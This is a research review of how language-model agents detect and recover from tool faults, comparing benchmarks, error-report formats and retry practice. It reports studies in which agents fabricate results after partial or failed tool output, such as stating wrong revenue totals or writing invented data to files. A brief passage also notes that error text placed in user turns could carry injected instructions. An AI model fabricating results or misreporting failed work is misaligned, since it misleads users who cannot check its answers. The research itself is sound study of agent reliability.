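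Testing systems by making them fail on purpose is older than language models. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random to check that the rest of the system can replace them. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) uses Chaos Monkey to illustrate "chaos engineering", the practice of injecting faults into production systems and observing how they respond. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents.

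### Why a fault-free baseline is needed

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks when a tool times out. The timeout had a large effect if the agent normally completes 95%, and almost none if it normally completes 62%.

Agents also vary from run to run. The 63.3% agreement between clean runs in Kraishan's experiment is an average across models; agreement was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, but only 41.7% for three of the other models. A researcher who treated one clean run as the correct result would count more than half of those three models' runs as damaged, even with no fault.

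*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a testing tool that corrupts one tool response and holds all the others constant. This removes other variation in the tools, but the model's choices can still differ between runs, so each test needs to be repeated.

### Noticing a fault, changing plan and recovering

Kraishan's experiment, published in October 2026, used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The benchmark's tools, which include a file system, a trading service and a ticketing system, are Python programs that keep track of their own state. Six models attempted each task twice under five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a plausible but wrong value. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920.

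Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

Kraishan scored three things separately:

- **Noticing.** The agent's next message treats the result as a problem.
- **Changing plan.** The agent's next action differs from the one that failed, in either the tool or the arguments.
- **Recovering.** The environment ends in the same state as in a clean run by the same model.

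An agent can change its plan without having noticed the fault. A new plan isn't always the right response, either, because after a timeout the best action may be to repeat the same call.

| Condition | Treated as a problem | Ended in the same state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
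| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated 91.3% of the loud failures as problems, and 58.8% of the quiet ones. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so a quiet failure raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Timing doesn't explain the gap between loud and quiet failures, since timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step.

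Only the missing-tool fault clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan attributes this to the fact that no retry can bring back a lost tool. But according to the method description, each fault occurs once and later calls work normally. If that also applies to the missing tool, some agents may have failed because they treated the tool as unavailable after the error message and never tried it again.

The 60.4% recovery rate after a tool returns a wrong value may overstate how often agents recover, because it is based only on the state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user can still count as recovered.

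Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. Across all fault types, recovery was 55.6% when agents noticed and 55.7% when they didn't, but that comparison is misleading because wrong values were hard to notice and did little damage on this measure.

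Agents rarely got stuck in exact loops, repeating identical calls in under 2% of trials. They called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the fault type, but usually with different arguments.

These results have two weaknesses. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the fault, based on what the agent wrote, so an agent that dealt with a problem without mentioning it counted as not noticing. The model's labels matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that Kraishan also labelled by hand. Each trial also had a limit of 15 tool calls, which cut off 27% of trials, including many with no fault. Some of those agents might have recovered with more calls.

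### Reasoning models and reminders to check

Kraishan's six models formed three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair was a reasoning version, which works through the problem internally before it acts. The reasoning versions detected faults less often than their partners, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed plan more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered about equally often.

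The evidence is strongest for Qwen, where the reasoning version's rate of noticing faults was 16.6 points lower. DeepSeek's result is harder to interpret because its reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness did not run. Three pairs with a small reasoning budget (2,048 tokens) are weak evidence about current reasoning models in general.

Kraishan also tried adding a line to the prompt that told the two Claude models to check each result against what they expected. This made no measurable difference. The agents noticed 60.6% of quiet failures without the line and 59.6% with it.

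In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min, Chang and Bisk gave models a faulty calculator and asked whether to accept or reject its answers. According to Kraishan's summary, the models often accepted wrong answers, but a short disclaimer in the prompt helped them catch more of the errors. Kraishan suggests that models can judge a single output on request more easily than they can spot an anomaly in the middle of a longer task.

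That may be part of the reason, but results from another benchmark, ToolMaze, show that a warning can also help in longer tasks.

### ToolMaze: retry, reroute or stop

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze from 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking flights, converting currencies and controlling smart-home devices. They tested nine models on 400 tasks, with a limit of 25 steps.

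Each fault in ToolMaze is either explicit (loud) or implicit (quiet). It is also either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent. After a permanent fault, the agent should take another route if the task offers one, and otherwise stop and report the failure.

The table gives the share of tasks that five of the models passed, without any warning that tools might fail:

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
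|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 42.5% | 15.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The implicit faults did by far the most damage, even though Zhu and colleagues designed them to be obvious. A weather tool might report −50°C in a city, or a list might be described as having ten items but contain only two. In Kraishan's experiment, wrong values barely changed the end state. The scoring probably explains the difference. A ToolMaze run passes only if the agent deals with the fault by retrying, rerouting or stopping, so an agent that carries on with a bad value usually fails.

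Agents were also poor at stopping. On tasks with only one route, a permanent explicit fault should end the run, but the nine models passed only 1% to 9% of these tests. The standard prompt partly explains these results, because it included an instruction to complete every sub-task and skip none, but nothing about stopping. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and report the error honestly, but still fail the test because it went on to the next sub-task.

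Zhu and colleagues then used a prompt that warned of tool failures, listed what to check in a result, and told the agent to stop if no alternative existed. On the one-route tasks with a permanent explicit fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 9% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 21%. Across all four fault types, Claude's average rose from 21.9% to 42.0%.

This prompt was much more specific than Kraishan's single line, which may be why it worked. Part of the gain must come from telling agents the rule for stopping, rather than from better detection. The researchers also used the warning only in runs with a fault, so their results don't show whether it would make agents abandon tasks when nothing is wrong. Even with the warning, the recovery rate averaged 37 points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones.

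(Other researchers have since used ToolMaze to test remedies, including Woo and colleagues, who changed how the error reaches the model.)

### Do larger models cope better?

Among the six open-weight models on ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size went with a 17.9-point gain in fault-free success but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that handling faults is a separate ability that doesn't simply come with scale. Six models from several makers are weak evidence for a trend, because they differ in much more than size.

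In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) compared two models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B. They injected faults into tools connected through MCP and ran both models in three agent frameworks. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. However, most of the faults were permanent, so some tasks may have been impossible for a model of any size.

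### Bench2Robust: controlling whether recovery is possible

When a tool fails at random, an agent that blindly retries may look competent because the fault happened to clear, while an agent that makes a sensible choice may run into a second fault. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by fixing in advance what each task requires. In some tasks the original tool stays usable, so retrying can work. In others it blocks one tool for the whole task, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In a third group it blocks every route. It also adds random faults to the calls it hasn't blocked.

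The Amazon team tested seven models on ten sets of tasks from existing benchmarks, mostly customer service. Faults lowered the pass rate in 69 of the 70 pairings of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of 50 airline tasks, where the difference was within the noise. Strong performance without faults offered limited protection. For example, GLM-4.7 passed 77.5% of a set of function-calling tasks without faults and 38.5% with them.

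These faults were much more frequent than most agents would meet in practice. Each unblocked call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to a maximum of five per task, so an agent making ten calls had about a 0.6% chance of ten clean results. Chen and colleagues call this an intentionally severe test, and they also tried lower rates on one small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Chance of a fault per call | Pass rate |
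|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 53.2% |

The same model passed about 64% of these tasks without faults, so even a 5% fault rate cost it roughly 11 points.

In Bench2Robust, loud failures lowered scores more than quiet ones, the reverse of ToolMaze. Qwen3-4B passed 6.2% of tasks with server errors and 33.8% of those with factual errors in the results. This is probably because a loud failure stops the call from running, while a quiet one lets it run and changes only what the agent reads. A booking can therefore go through even if the agent sees the wrong details. Which kind of failure looks worse depends a good deal on whether the score reflects what the agent was led to believe.

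The benchmark also leaves out cases where a timeout hides an action that succeeded, because its loud faults always block the call. Nor does it test whether agents stop when they should. Chen and colleagues used the tasks with no remaining route only to train models, because the graders they inherited give no credit for stopping.

### Faults in the model's own API

A harness also depends on the service that runs the model. AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool, intercepts responses from that service and replaces them with server errors, timeouts, empty replies, truncated text, garbled characters or replies in the wrong format. It can do this once, on every call, at random, or on the first three calls. These options, together with some combined faults, give 65 configurations.

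The effect varied widely between systems. MapCoder passes code through a fixed series of stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its solve rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell by 48.6 percentage points. The solve rate of a single agent with tools fell by only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger tasks from real software projects.

This is encouraging because the single agent is by far the closest to a normal coding agent. An agent that works in a loop can take another turn after a bad response, whereas a fixed pipeline may pass it to the next stage. But the two systems did different tasks, and AgentChaos reports only the size of the drop, which may be small just because an agent solved few tasks to begin with.

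The project's figures only partly support its conclusion that a system's architecture determines its robustness. It bases that conclusion on four systems ranking in the same order with all four models tested. MapCoder did lose the most with every model, but the order of the other three changed. EvoMAC lost the least of the four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2.

AgentChaos also reports a split between loud and quiet failures at this level. Systems tend to detect and retry server errors and timeouts but accept truncated or empty responses as valid. Truncation caused the largest drops in performance, and attempts to diagnose it from the agent's output succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

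### Experiments with real files and a shell

Most of these experiments use simulated tools that look little like a terminal. RetryRealistic, from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), is closer to one. It gives agents real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a shell limited to 24 commands, such as `grep`, `sed` and `python3`. The paper reports 2,100 runs with a fault, covering four models, 30 tasks and nine types of fault.

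The researchers compared each final answer with the truth and classified it as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

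Claude Haiku 4.5 was right nearly as often as DeepSeek V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. That difference may matter more than the success rate to a user who can't check the answer.

Partial results were the most dangerous fault, and 38.3% of the runs with them ended in a fabrication. In one case, a file read returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the operating system denied permission, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated a result in 15.3%.

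Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents fabricate because they accept bad data when they first receive it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This comparison is weak evidence because a partial result never visibly fails, so runs with that fault fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. In a better test, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to far more fabrication than a refusal did.

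They also claim that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Fault type explained about 6% of the variation and the model about 4%, so most of the variation came from other factors, such as the particular task or chance.

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose by 8.3 points. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults, but Kraishan told every agent to work step by step, including the non-reasoning versions. Some written reasoning may help an agent catch bad data, while a longer internal reasoning phase may add nothing more.

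The study's grading method, which compares an agent's answers with the correct ones, is also more reliable than judging the agent's behaviour from its text. Two language models agreed 94% of the time when they graded this way, compared with 67% when they sorted runs into categories such as "retry loop" or "drift".

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests agents on API faults that all come with HTTP 200 and a well-formed reply. From a terminal, the agents use `curl` to query a catalogue of 400 records and count the records that match several conditions. In one fault, the server ignores the last filter, as a real service might after renaming a field. The fault repeats on every call, so retrying returns the same wrong count and the agent has to check the count another way.

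Neither of these setups covers a full coding session. RetryRealistic's shell is mainly for reading and transforming data, and its longest tasks need at least seven tool calls. An agent that installs packages, edits code and runs tests for an hour has many more chances to encounter a fault, but also more chances to discover it, for instance when a later test fails.

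## Experiments on how an error is reported to the model

After a tool fails, the harness controls what the model reads next. It can pass on the raw error, add advice, substitute its own description of the failure, or delete the failed call from the history. Several groups have kept the failure the same and varied only how it is reported. The report can substantially change the agent's next action, but which version works best depends on the model and on whether retrying the same call could work.

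### When a recorded failure makes a repeat more likely

Harnesses normally leave a failed call and its error message in the history, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small open models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). In a typical test item, an agent must list the events on a certain day. The history shows it calling `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')` and getting an error, because the tool accepts only dates in the format 2026-09-19.

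The study measures how much the record of the failure changes the model's probability of writing the same wrong call again. This change is the corrective gain, G:

G = log P(failed call | history before the attempt) − log P(failed call | history with the attempt and its error)

The gain is positive when the record made a repeat less likely, which is the harness's intended effect, and negative when it made a repeat more likely.

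The gain was negative for all six models and averaged about −1.03 nats (natural-log units) per token of the call, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely. The effect was about the same size in a simulated office with twelve tools and in a program-repair task with real Python error messages, where Gumaan tested three of the models.

The study also compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. In the office tasks, the failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. A high share doesn't always lead to a repeat, though. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of items on average. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

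A failed attempt adds two things to the history: the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." This splits the negative of the gain into two terms:

−G = copying term + meaning term

The copying term is the rise in the call's log-probability when the history contains the call and the neutral reply. The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces that reply. For the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, the copying term was 21.69 nats for the whole call and the meaning term was 2.23, for a total of 23.92.

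If the model had used the error message to avoid the call, the meaning term would have been negative. Across the models, copying accounted for 83% of the harm. The error message itself made the models slightly more likely to repeat the call in the office tasks, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again, but slightly less likely to do so in program repair.

A corrected call shares most of its text with the failed one, so copying should make both more likely. Both did become more likely, but the failed call gained more. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.30 nats on average, while the gap between the two calls moved by 13.12 nats in favour of the failed one.

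In tests on two of the models, neither shortening the error message nor lengthening it to name the right argument had a measurable effect. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat of that call slightly more likely. A repeat was also much more likely after two identical failures in a row than after one.

### Remedies for repeated calls

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks of up to six steps, under six versions of the harness. In two versions, the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, based on the type of error. In two, it blocked the model from repeating an earlier failed call exactly.

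| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both, but blocked repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
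| Used a description and blocked repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most repeated calls. Deletion restores the history that led to the failed call, so a model that always picks the most probable token will write the same call again. Random sampling would probably weaken this effect, but the study didn't test it.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run, the model wrote the same faulty `write_file` call five times. When the harness blocked the repeat, the model wrote the call again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. In addition, about 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the task needed a tool call, and changing how errors are reported will not fix that.

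The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat (the drop from 31% to 24% was within the noise), yet the model solved 14 tasks instead of 10. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The experiment used one small model and 24 tasks, so the result could easily fail to hold elsewhere.

### Placement, guidance and history in larger models

All the failed calls in Gumaan's test items were wrong, so repeating them was always a mistake, which is not the case after a transient error. Woo and colleagues tested transient, fixable and permanent errors on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They varied four aspects of the report:

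- Placement: the error stays in the tool result, or the harness restates it as a note in a user message.
- Guidance: the harness adds a sentence about what to do next, or adds nothing. The sentence for transient errors ends "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."
- History: the failed call and its result stay in the conversation, or the harness removes them.
- Turn structure: the note goes at the end of an existing message, or it opens a new user turn after the failure.

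The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as looking up a flight. The table shows how often four of the models chose the correct next action. For the "note" columns, the harness removed the failed call and added a guidance note to the user's original request.

| Model | Transient: error only | Transient: with guidance | Transient: note | Permanent: error only | Permanent: with guidance | Permanent: note |
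|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

When the tool result contained only the error, most models gave up on calls that would have worked on a retry. Adding one sentence of guidance solved this for some of the newer models. The others mostly ignored the sentence when it was in the tool result but followed it when it was in the note.

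However, when the note only restated the error, without guidance, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 30% of permanent errors instead of 100%, and Qwen3-8B stopped after 60%. Such a note seems to prompt some models to retry whether or not a retry can work.

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and kept calling the tool after permanent errors. Removing the failed call made this slightly worse, and stronger wording didn't help. When the text said "Do not call any tool again," the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the failed call stayed in the history and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. It also usually stopped once the history contained two or three of its own failed calls. Whether it stopped apparently depended more on the structure of the conversation than on what the messages said.

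Woo and colleagues therefore tested another form, which keeps the failed call and its error and adds the note with guidance in a new user turn. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the original history, but only 2% when the harness replaced the failed call with a note. It stopped after 100% when the harness kept the call and added the new turn.

The two forms did about equally well in these scenarios for models other than Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, with an average difference of at most 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse when the failed call was kept. So keeping the call is the safer default, but it isn't the best choice for every model.

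Tests on real coding histories give some further reason to keep the failed call. The researchers inserted errors at 30 points in six sessions of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8% of cases when the failed call stayed and 45.6% when the harness removed it. Under a stricter score, which rejected responses that added other calls to the right one, the gap narrowed to 6.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed only a small difference. Both models did 34.4 points better with the kept call and the note than with the original history, so adding a note with guidance mattered more than keeping the failed call.

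### Does a better report help agents finish tasks?

A better next action may still not lead the model to complete the task. To test whether it does, Woo and colleagues modified an inference engine, the program that runs the model, to use the error format that keeps the failed call and adds a new user turn. Their software recognises a failure from error flags and wording, classifies it, and adds the matching guidance.

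On ToolMaze, this raised the pass rate under explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Among the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from transient faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. A run with a transient fault passes only if the model calls the failed tool at least twice, so advice to retry directly targets the pass criterion.

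The software's main limitation was that it often failed to recognise the kind of error. It attached the right guidance to 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. In a comparison condition that gave the harness the exact kind of each fault, the pass rate was another 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones, even though the guidance was in the tool result, where several models had tended to ignore it. Identifying the kind of error therefore probably matters more than finding the best place for the message.

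On Loud/Quiet, results changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, which is no measurable gain, possibly because there was little to gain. In Kraishan's original experiment, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery, and Woo and colleagues' software gives no guidance for that fault because the error message doesn't show whether the tool's absence is temporary.

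They also ran a small test with Qwen Code, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on six tasks each. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests. In the most informative version, the service always returned HTTP 403 with a message that a token was required.

| | Original error report | With the note and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the access problem | 67% (8B), 50% (32B) | 100% for both |
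| Average requests to the service | 7.7 (8B), 3.8 (32B) | 1 for both |
| Runs that wrote a result file | 33% (8B), 50% (32B) | None |

One added message prevented both the useless requests and the fabrication, since any result file in this test had to contain invented data. The evidence is thin, with 12 runs per condition. When the service returned HTTP 503 twice and then worked, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the added message and three without it, while Qwen3-8B passed two with it and three without it.

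### What to do with the failed call

Woo and colleagues also calculated corrective gain on their own scenarios and found that it was positive on average, whereas Gumaan had found it negative. It averaged +0.45 nats per token for a group of models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and +0.52 for a group with 27 to 70 billion. It was negative on only about 12% of items, so the record of a failure usually made these models less likely to repeat it.

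Model size probably explains part of the difference, because Gumaan found a weaker negative effect in the larger models of each family. A trend line through the six small models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against trusting an estimate so far outside the tested range. Woo and colleagues' results suggest that the change happens at a smaller model size, though they used different scenarios and error messages.

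A positive gain helps only if the call was wrong. After a transient error, the model should repeat the call, and a positive gain makes that less likely. This fits the low repeat rates in the table of next actions, where Qwen3-8B never retried after a transient error when it was given only the error message. A harness built to stop loops could make this worse. For example, the description in Gumaan's experiment includes the statement "that call is not repeatable", which would be false after a 503.

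Taken together, the two studies suggest that the harness should first work out whether the same call can succeed, and only then decide how to report the failure:

- If the call can succeed and is safe to repeat, the harness should tell the model so, or repeat the call itself before the model sees the error. The wording of an error is not enough to establish that a retry is safe.
- If the agent needs to change the call or stop, the harness should keep the failed call for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, and put the advice in a new user turn. For models below about 2 billion, a description in place of the call is probably better.
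- If the harness can't tell, it should pass on the error unchanged. Wrong advice can send the agent into pointless retries or make it abandon a call that would have worked.

Neither study tested this combination as a whole, but both give a reason not to delete a failed call without replacing it. In Gumaan's experiment, doing so led the model to repeat the same mistake. After a transient error, deletion would also often lead a model to repeat the call, which is the right action, but a harness that has identified the error as transient can retry the call itself.

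Woo and colleagues cite similar advice from the agent company Manus, which recommends keeping failed actions in the history so that the model can see what failed and avoid repeating it. This advice fits the results for larger models better than those for very small ones.

Reporting an error in a user turn also creates a security risk. The user turn repeats text from a tool, and models tend to give user messages more authority than tool results, so someone who controls the error message could use it to slip in instructions. Woo and colleagues point out this risk but didn't test it. A harness could reduce it by writing the user turn from a fixed template and leaving the tool's error text in the tool result.

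### What the message should contain

In 2024, the coding agent SWE-agent already gave its model specific feedback on failed edits. Its harness ran a syntax checker on each edit. If the edit introduced an error, the harness discarded it and showed the model what was wrong so that it could try again.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested which parts of such feedback help. The experiment used 50 short text-adventure games, in which a model submits a plan of up to four commands and has four attempts to win. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the plan failed because the chest was already open. The most detailed feedback identified the bad command and listed up to 12 commands that would have worked at that point, including, in this case, one to take the spork from the chest.

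| Feedback after an invalid command | Games won of 50, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won of 50, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in JSON, with an error label | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands, and putting it in JSON made no clear difference. On 15 of the games, both models won no more often with eight attempts than with four when they saw only the raw error.

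In coding work, a service that rejects the field `assignee` could list the fields it accepts. The benefit would often be smaller than in the games, because a list of 12 valid commands can contain the exact command the player needs, while a failing test comes with no such list. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks, but the first answer passed the visible test every time, so the model never received feedback.

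For database queries, however, replacing the raw error with a hint made little difference. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on writing queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. When a query failed, the model received either the raw database error or a hint that another model call had written after checking the query against the database's structure. Across 1,917 corrections, the results exactly matched the reference answer 19.9% of the time with raw errors and 20.9% with hints.

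A difference in what the models already knew helps reconcile the two studies. The models that wrote queries had the database's structure in their prompt, so they knew the valid names, whereas the players in the text games had no list of valid commands until the feedback supplied one. A longer error message is probably most useful when it contains something the model can't already see.

Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from detecting the failure and trying again. Their system recovered 91.7% of failed queries, but "recovered" means only that the new query returned something. Many of the new results differed from the reference, as the much lower rate of exact matches shows. They also did not test a retry without error text, so the raw message may have helped more than their conclusion implies.

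OpenDev, the terminal agent Bui describes, sorts failures into six types (permission error, missing file, edit mismatch, syntax error, rate limit and timeout) and adds a short recovery hint for that type just before the model's next turn. After an edit mismatch, for instance, the hint is that the file has changed and the agent should read it again and retry. OpenDev gives at most three hints for the same error, because early versions without a limit sometimes got stuck responding to the hints themselves.

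Bui reports that specific hints worked much better than a general "try again", and that reminders worked better in user messages than in system messages. Both observations fit Woo and colleagues' results, but Bui gives no figures for either. OpenDev cuts error messages to 200 characters, which could remove a list of valid options.

Many tools give the harness too little information to choose a hint reliably. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined 21 failures from ten MCP servers. Machine-readable fields identified 18 as failures and gave a broad idea of what to do in 8, but never gave the specific cause, the part to fix or whether it was safe to repeat the call. The error text identified a cause in 19 cases and the part to fix in 18, but it never indicated whether a repeat was safe. The sample contained no timeouts or rate limits, where knowing whether a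 repeat is safe would be most useful.

Adding a code for the cause of an error may not be enough for a model to choose the right response. Mehan asked two small models to choose a response to each failure, with five tries per failure. Llama 3.2 3B chose the preferred response 42 times out of 105 when given the original error, and 39 times when a cause code was added. When the message named the preferred response in plain words, the model chose it all 105 times. This result mainly shows that the model can follow an instruction, but it fits Woo and colleagues' finding that models often need the next action stated explicitly.

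### Error messages and frontier models

More recent models can follow such advice too literally. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 168 scenarios in which a tool call fails. The agents had no terminal and could call only the task's tools.

In some scenarios, the agent's login had expired, and the agent could fix this by calling the login tool again. The models recovered in 82% of runs when the error message gave only the cause. When the message also included an instruction to run a login command in a terminal, the recovery rate fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell the most, from 75% to 6%, and the model usually ended its turn without trying the login tool. When the message named the login tool instead of the terminal command, the average rate rose back to 84%.

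The same message may be harmless to a coding agent with a shell, since the agent could run the command. But the result shows that advice suited to one agent can stop another. If the tool's messages can't be changed at the source, the harness can remove the advice before it reaches the model. Xu and Wu had a small model delete any sentence that told the caller what to do, and recovery returned to 82%.

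The effect of the wording also depended on the type of failure. When the call itself was malformed, every version of the message gave a recovery rate within four points of "Operation failed." These models could apparently see the mistake in their own call. For a rate limit, on the other hand, the wording changed almost everything:

| Message after a rate limit | Recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
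| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and advice to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

The vague message worked better than the accurate one because more agents retried after seeing it, and in this test the second call always worked. Stopping was not unreasonable, since a real service might have refused the second call, and the agents had no clock and couldn't wait. But the last row shows that they would retry when the message specified exactly which call to make.

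Xu and Wu changed only the text of the tool result and didn't measure corrective gain. Woo and colleagues measured it, moved the error into a user message and removed the failed call from the history, but they tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. These studies therefore don't show whether frontier models respond in the same way to the position of an error or the presence of a failed call. The stopping failure in Llama-3.3-70B is a reason to test a new format before adopting it, because that model handled permanent errors well until the harness used a format meant to help.

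## Retrying API calls that may already have taken effect

After a timeout, an agent must decide whether to resend the request, usually without an error message that shows whether resending is safe. Resending a request to charge a card, open an issue or start a deployment can repeat the action.

### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $50, and the call times out. There are three possibilities:

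- **The request never ran.** The network lost it, or the service crashed before acting on it. The agent should send it again.
- **The request ran, but the reply got lost.** The customer has paid, and another request would charge them twice.
- **The request is still on its way.** It may be sitting in a queue, and it will run after the agent has stopped waiting.

The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. An HTTP 500 can be just as ambiguous. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, advises developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns a 500 as unknown.

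Li (2026) adds in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a batch of changes can stop halfway and that the network can deliver one request twice. The goal in every case is for each required action to happen exactly once.

### Ordinary retry practice

Programmers faced this problem long before agents existed. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes the usual method, in which a client waits longer after each failed attempt, up to a maximum. The client also randomizes the wait, which is called jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all retry together.

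AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula in the current version of Amazon's cloud libraries, which developers have to switch on for now:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2^retry)

The retry count starts at 0, and the base is 0.05 seconds after a transient error or 1 second after a rate limit. A client that hits a rate limit waits up to 1 second before its first retry and up to 2 seconds before its second. By default, the library gives up after that. If the service sends a waiting time in a header, the library follows it up to a maximum of five seconds beyond the delay it had calculated. A harness that gets a longer `Retry-After` should wait the full time or stop, since an early retry will probably fail too.

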